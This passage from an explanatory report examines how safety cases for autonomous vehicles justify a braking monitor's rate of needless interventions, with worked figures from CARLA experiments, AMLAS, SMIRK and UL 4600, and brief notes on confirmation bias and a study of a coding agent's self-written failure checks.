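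The models also underrated some hazards. With examples alone, they rated 14.9% of the hazards the engineers had placed at levels A to C as needing no special safety measures. When they had to write out their reasoning, this rose to 41.0%. Boeing also underrated the hazard from MCAS. Underrating is more dangerous than overrating because it would lead developers to apply too little rigour to a real hazard.

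When describing hazards, the language models were very good at naming the people at risk, scoring up to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were poor at linking the hazardous event to its cause and driving situation, scoring at most 0.20 from another language model whose scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers. They often left out details that affect whether a driver can respond in time, such as a downhill road or the distance to the car in front.

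Wu and colleagues tested only one malfunction, so the scores may not apply to needless braking. For both hazards, though, an analyst has to judge how people will react when a car does something unexpected. For now, the results support using language models to suggest situations that engineers may have overlooked, with the engineers still deciding the ratings.

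## How a safety case justifies the rate

A hazard analysis can show that a needless emergency stop is dangerous and suggest how one might happen. Before the vehicle enters service, the developer also has to convince others, such as a regulator or an independent assessor, that such stops will be rare and mild enough. The safety case is the argument for this, and it needs five premises to justify a monitor's nuisance rate.

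| Premise | Evidence it needs | Objection most likely to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer defines and counts nuisance interventions correctly | Written criteria and independent reviewers | The count excuses stops at limits that are too cautious |
| The rate is below a stated limit with stated confidence | Enough driving in conditions like those of service | The test did not match the roads, the weather or the current software |
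| The harm per intervention is bounded | Tests of the fallback and data on following traffic | A few stops in bad places do most of the harm |
| Lowering the rate did not push missed interventions past their own limit | The same dangerous situations, run before and after the change | The average hides one kind of danger that the monitor now misses |
| All this stays true in service | Indicators with limits and a rule for re-testing | The policy has changed since the tests |

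A low intervention rate does not establish the first premise. *LabGuard* (2026) tested safety monitors on simulated laboratory robots, found that they intervened at a rate of at most 0.5%, and took this as confirmation that they make no spurious interventions. But if real dangers made up 0.1% of the same total, a rate of 0.5% would mean that at least four-fifths of the interventions were needless.

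The harm per intervention is hard to measure on the road when needless stops are rare. To show that no more than one needless stop in 1,000 injures someone, a developer needs about 3,000 needless stops without an injury. At one needless stop per 10,000 km, that takes 30 million km of driving. The evidence therefore has to come mostly from track tests, simulation and measurements of how closely other drivers follow.

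*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes reporting three numbers for a monitor: the hazard it removes, the hazard that remains, and the useful performance lost because of it, called the availability cost. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports such figures for a system that uses a camera to land an aircraft. Combining two monitors, one for the permitted operating conditions and one for unfamiliar images, cut the remaining hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, but with an availability cost of 0.275. These scores depend on how the evaluator values hazards and lost performance, so a safety case has to justify those values as well.

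### Multiplying by one minus the coverage

Multiplying two numbers seems to let developers avoid most of the testing. If the policy lets dangerous situations arise at a rate *h*, and the monitor's coverage is *c*, the accident rate is *h*(1 − *c*). Showing directly that accidents happen less than once in 10 million km takes about 30 million km without one. Showing that dangerous situations arise less than once in 100,000 km takes only 300,000 km without one, and showing 99% coverage takes about 300 staged dangerous situations without a miss. Multiplying the two limits gives the same limit of one accident in 10 million km. After retraining the policy, the developer would measure *h* again and keep the old *c*.

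In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call this solution "illusory" because the monitor's coverage also depends on the policy. If the policy learns to avoid the dangers that the monitor handles well, the monitor is left with those it handles badly.

The researchers tested this in the CARLA driving simulator with five successive versions of one learned policy. The monitor, which used LiDAR and conventional software to brake for obstacles, stayed the same throughout. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, and each scenario ended when the car crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the recorded commands with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This kept an early false alarm from changing what happened next, so they could see whether the monitor would have prevented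 that particular crash.

The table compares the second version of the policy with the fifth.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

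The fifth version was safer by itself in all four conditions, but with the monitor it crashed more often in all four. The average crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. A developer who used the old coverage figure would have predicted 0.107, 39% too low. Training did not always make the monitored car crash more, since the first version had averaged 0.256 with the monitor.

With twice the vehicles on the road, the false alarm rate also changed, doubling from 0.4% of safe simulation steps for the first version to 0.8% for the fifth. At ten steps a second, that is a rise from 144 to 288 an hour, although the monitor had not changed. These figures include any alarm raised more than two seconds before a crash, so some of the alarms may have been early rather than false.

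The cars in this experiment crashed every few kilometres, far more often than any car on the road, and the five versions came from a single training run. The replay also prevented the monitor from causing crashes itself. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect can happen, without estimating how common it is. This proof is enough to invalidate a safety case that assumes constant coverage.

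### A better policy and a less safe car

Suppose a monitor handles 99% of stationary obstacles but only 20% of pedestrians who step out from behind a parked van. After retraining, the policy has lost nearly all its trouble with stationary obstacles, but it has also learned to pass parked vans faster.

| Per million km | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations with stationary obstacles | 90 | 5 |
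| Dangerous situations with hidden pedestrians | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |
| Coverage | 91% | 40% |
| Accidents | 8.9 | 12.1 |

The new policy creates 80% fewer dangerous situations, but the car has 35% more accidents. A calculation using the old coverage would have given 1.8 accidents, about a seventh of the true number. If the number of hidden pedestrians had stayed at ten, accidents would have fallen slightly, to 8.1. If the monitor handles each kind of situation as well as before, total accidents can rise only if some kind becomes more frequent. Developers can therefore improve the calculation by measuring the rate and the coverage separately for each kind of danger, though a new policy may also make situations of the same kind harder.

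The better policy also makes the nuisance rate harder to justify. Suppose the monitor makes 1,000 nuisance interventions per million km with either policy. Over that distance, it handles 91 demands with the old policy and 8 with the new one, so the number of nuisance interventions per needed one rises from about 11 to about 125. If a nuisance intervention does 1% of the harm that a needed one averts, the monitor goes from being well worth having to doing more harm than good.

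*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in coverage with a simulated robot arm that puts a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged from a camera picture whether each attempt had succeeded. Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. In a common failure, the arm kept holding the cube above the tray floor. The judge wrongly accepted 31.1% of these failures without training and 50.0% with it. With training, more of the remaining failures had the cube below the tray's rim, which hid the gap beneath the cube. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 such failures below the rim and none of 160 above it.

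Accepted failures of this kind still fell from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%, because the failures became nine times rarer while the share that the judge missed grew by a factor of only 1.6. In normal traffic in Terrosi and colleagues' study, dangerous situations became 1.7 times rarer but the missed share grew by a factor of 1.8, so the car became slightly less safe. Guan and colleagues' judge does not override anything, and the result comes from one judge, one task and one camera view. It confirms that coverage can fall as a policy improves, but it is not a second example of a system becoming less safe overall.

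### AMLAS and UL 4600

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. The method has six stages: the scope of the argument, the component's safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument, and if one fails, the developer may have to return to an earlier stage.

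In the second stage of AMLAS, developers translate the needs of the whole system into requirements for the component, including limits on both error rates. For an object detector, they work out the consequences of a false detection and of a missed one, and how many of each the system can tolerate. AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, so developers have to address elsewhere in the safety case the harm done by a needless stop.

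*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to policies that learn by trial and error. These policies have no fixed dataset to check, so plans for training, internal testing and verification replace it, and an independent team writes the verification plan. A single action is also hard to classify as safe or unsafe, so the requirements apply to whole missions. In the paper's example, a small vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out at least 60% of the time. Its energy drains at a constant rate even when it is stopped, so needless stops by a monitor would make it reach the goal less often. Such a requirement limits nuisance interventions indirectly, but it would not reveal a stop that endangered someone else.

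*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a complete, public example. SMIRK is a simulated emergency braking system for pedestrians. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects images unlike the training data, to prevent what the developers call ghost braking. They judged ghost braking very hard to control because a driver cannot counteract braking that has begun, but can brake for a pedestrian the system misses.

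The safety case sets a limit for each error. The table gives the results of independent verification.

| Error | Limit | Without the cage | With the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The cage made false positives 14 times rarer and misses almost 18 times more common, yet both rates were within their limits. The fourth premise requires this kind of evidence, but the result doesn't give a rate of ghost braking on the road. About 97% of the images contained a pedestrian, and most of the others showed cubes or pyramids. The cage rejected all these shapes, but that is little evidence of how it would handle animals, shadows or traffic cones. Most of the remaining false positives were distant children whom the network had located inaccurately, and braking for them would have been right.

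UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle instead of one component. Developers choose measures, called safety performance indicators, and attach each one to a claim in the safety case. If an indicator crosses its limit, that claim is in doubt. A developer could track both the rate of needless stops and how often those stops hurt someone.

Companies disclose much less than the SMIRK project. Waymo and Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, have published outlines of their safety arguments, but neither is known to have disclosed a limit for unneeded interventions or a measured rate. Fear of liability may be one reason. The SMIRK researchers report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, even for a system that runs only in a simulator.

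### A fragment for a braking monitor

Suppose a company operates driverless cars on mapped city roads at up to 50 km/h. The cars run version 4 of its policy and version 2 of its monitor. Reviewers outside the monitor's team judge by outcome whether each hard stop was needed. The figures below are invented.

| Claim | Limit | Evidence | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless hard stops are rare | 1 per 10,000 km | 2 in 70,000 km on the roads of the service | 1 per 11,100 km |
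| The monitor misses few demands | 5% | 6 misses in 300 staged demands | 3.9% |
| A needless stop rarely injures anyone | 1 in 1,000 | No injury in 3,000 simulated stops with recorded traffic behind | 1 in 1,000 |

If all three limits hold, needless stops injure someone at most once per 10 million km. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can be at least 85% confident that all three hold.

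The company also has to defend its choice of threshold. Suppose raising the threshold doubled the misses from three to six of the same 300 demands. If one demand arises every 100,000 km, that is one extra miss per 10 million km. Even if a missed demand did no more harm than a needless stop that injures someone, the new threshold would have to prevent at least one needless stop per 10,000 km to offset the extra misses.

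An assessor could challenge the count of needless stops. If the reviewers wrongly excused one disputed stop, the correct count is three in 70,000 km, the bound becomes one per 9,000 km, and the claim fails. The company could respond by counting every disputed stop as needless and planning a longer test. It would have to fix the distance in advance, because driving until the result looks good overstates the confidence.

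A more serious objection is that the staged demands may not match the dangers this version of the policy gets into, so the company needs evidence that they do. Suppose all six misses occurred in the 20 tests with hidden pedestrians, a miss rate of 30%. The overall rate is 2% only because these tests make up a fifteenth of the set. If hidden pedestrians account for half of the demands that the policy creates in service, the monitor will miss about 15% of demands, three times the limit.

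### Indicators in service and the cost of an update

Once the cars are in service, the company can keep counting needless stops. At the permitted rate, a fleet that drives 100,000 km a month would make ten a month. A rule that reopens the safety case at 16 or more would give a false alert in about 5% of months at that rate. If the rate were twice the permitted one, the rule would catch it within a month about 84% of the time. But in the test, the cars made only about three needless stops per 100,000 km. A rise to nine would be within the limit, but the company should still investigate what has changed.

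Indicators for the other premises could include near misses that the monitor did not respond to, collisions from behind, and the time a stopped car waits for remote staff to release it. Other events should reopen the case even if every indicator looks good:

- an update to the policy or the monitor
- a replaced or repositioned sensor
- a new city or season
- a change in how reviewers classify stops

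The indicators can be badly chosen, and *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) proposes further monitors to detect this. One responds when losses occur but no lower-level indicator has crossed its limit. For instance, if more drivers hit the company's cars from behind while the count of needless stops remains low, the company may be counting only full stops and missing harsh braking that ends before the car stops. Another responds when violations continue after the vehicle has been restricted. If the company lowers the speed limit after too many needless stops and the stops continue, it has probably misunderstood the cause.

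A policy update restarts the count of needless stops, but the proof of the monitor's detection range and the track tests of braking remain valid. The company can rerun the 300 staged demands automatically, though it may have to choose new ones. Ten test cars that each drive 200 km a day would take 35 days to repeat the 70,000 km. If the company updates the policy every month, it will never finish testing one version before it releases the next. It can update less often, use a larger fleet or first release the new version to a few cars under tighter limits.

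Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the policy and monitor together after every change, which they acknowledge takes far more work than assessing them separately. A developer can't avoid this by showing that an update only improved the policy. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) retrained a network that steers an aircraft along a runway, using its known failures. The new version failed much less often, but the paper warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses abilities it learned earlier.

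### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod. One of these aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. The same bias can easily affect a nuisance rate, because somebody has to decide whether each disputed stop was needed.

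An experiment with software agents supports the worry that authors are poor at finding faults in their own work. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), the AI coding agent Codex wrote programs that play the video game Seaquest, and the researchers then introduced changes that made the programs fail. The checks Codex had written into its programs missed 59% of 111 failures of a kind it had not seen. Asking Codex for a monitor reduced the misses to 30%, and showing it examples of other failures reduced them to 24%. A general monitor missed 3%. Human engineers may behave differently, but the experiment suggests that an independent check helps more than telling an author to look for failures.

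Defenders of safety cases reply that a safety case can include a search for faults in its own argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides standard "argument defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, alongside templates for safety monitors and for systems that change over time. A developer has to answer each defeater or weaken the claim. This helps only if whoever writes the defeaters wants to find a fault, and a generic list may omit the one that matters. A developer can also set the limits before testing and give the disputed stops to reviewers who don't know the running total.

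Publishing a safety case also lets outsiders check it. The SMIRK safety case identifies children as the most troublesome group and shows that the component met its limits for them, but the published counts point to a different problem. Of the 2,762 extra misses that the safety cage caused, 2,546 involved the only man in the verification images, a construction worker. All the extra misses were within 50 m. He should appear in about a third of the pedestrian images at that range, so the component missed him in roughly 9% of his images there. The component still passed because the 7% limit applies to all pedestrians together, but it is also required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.
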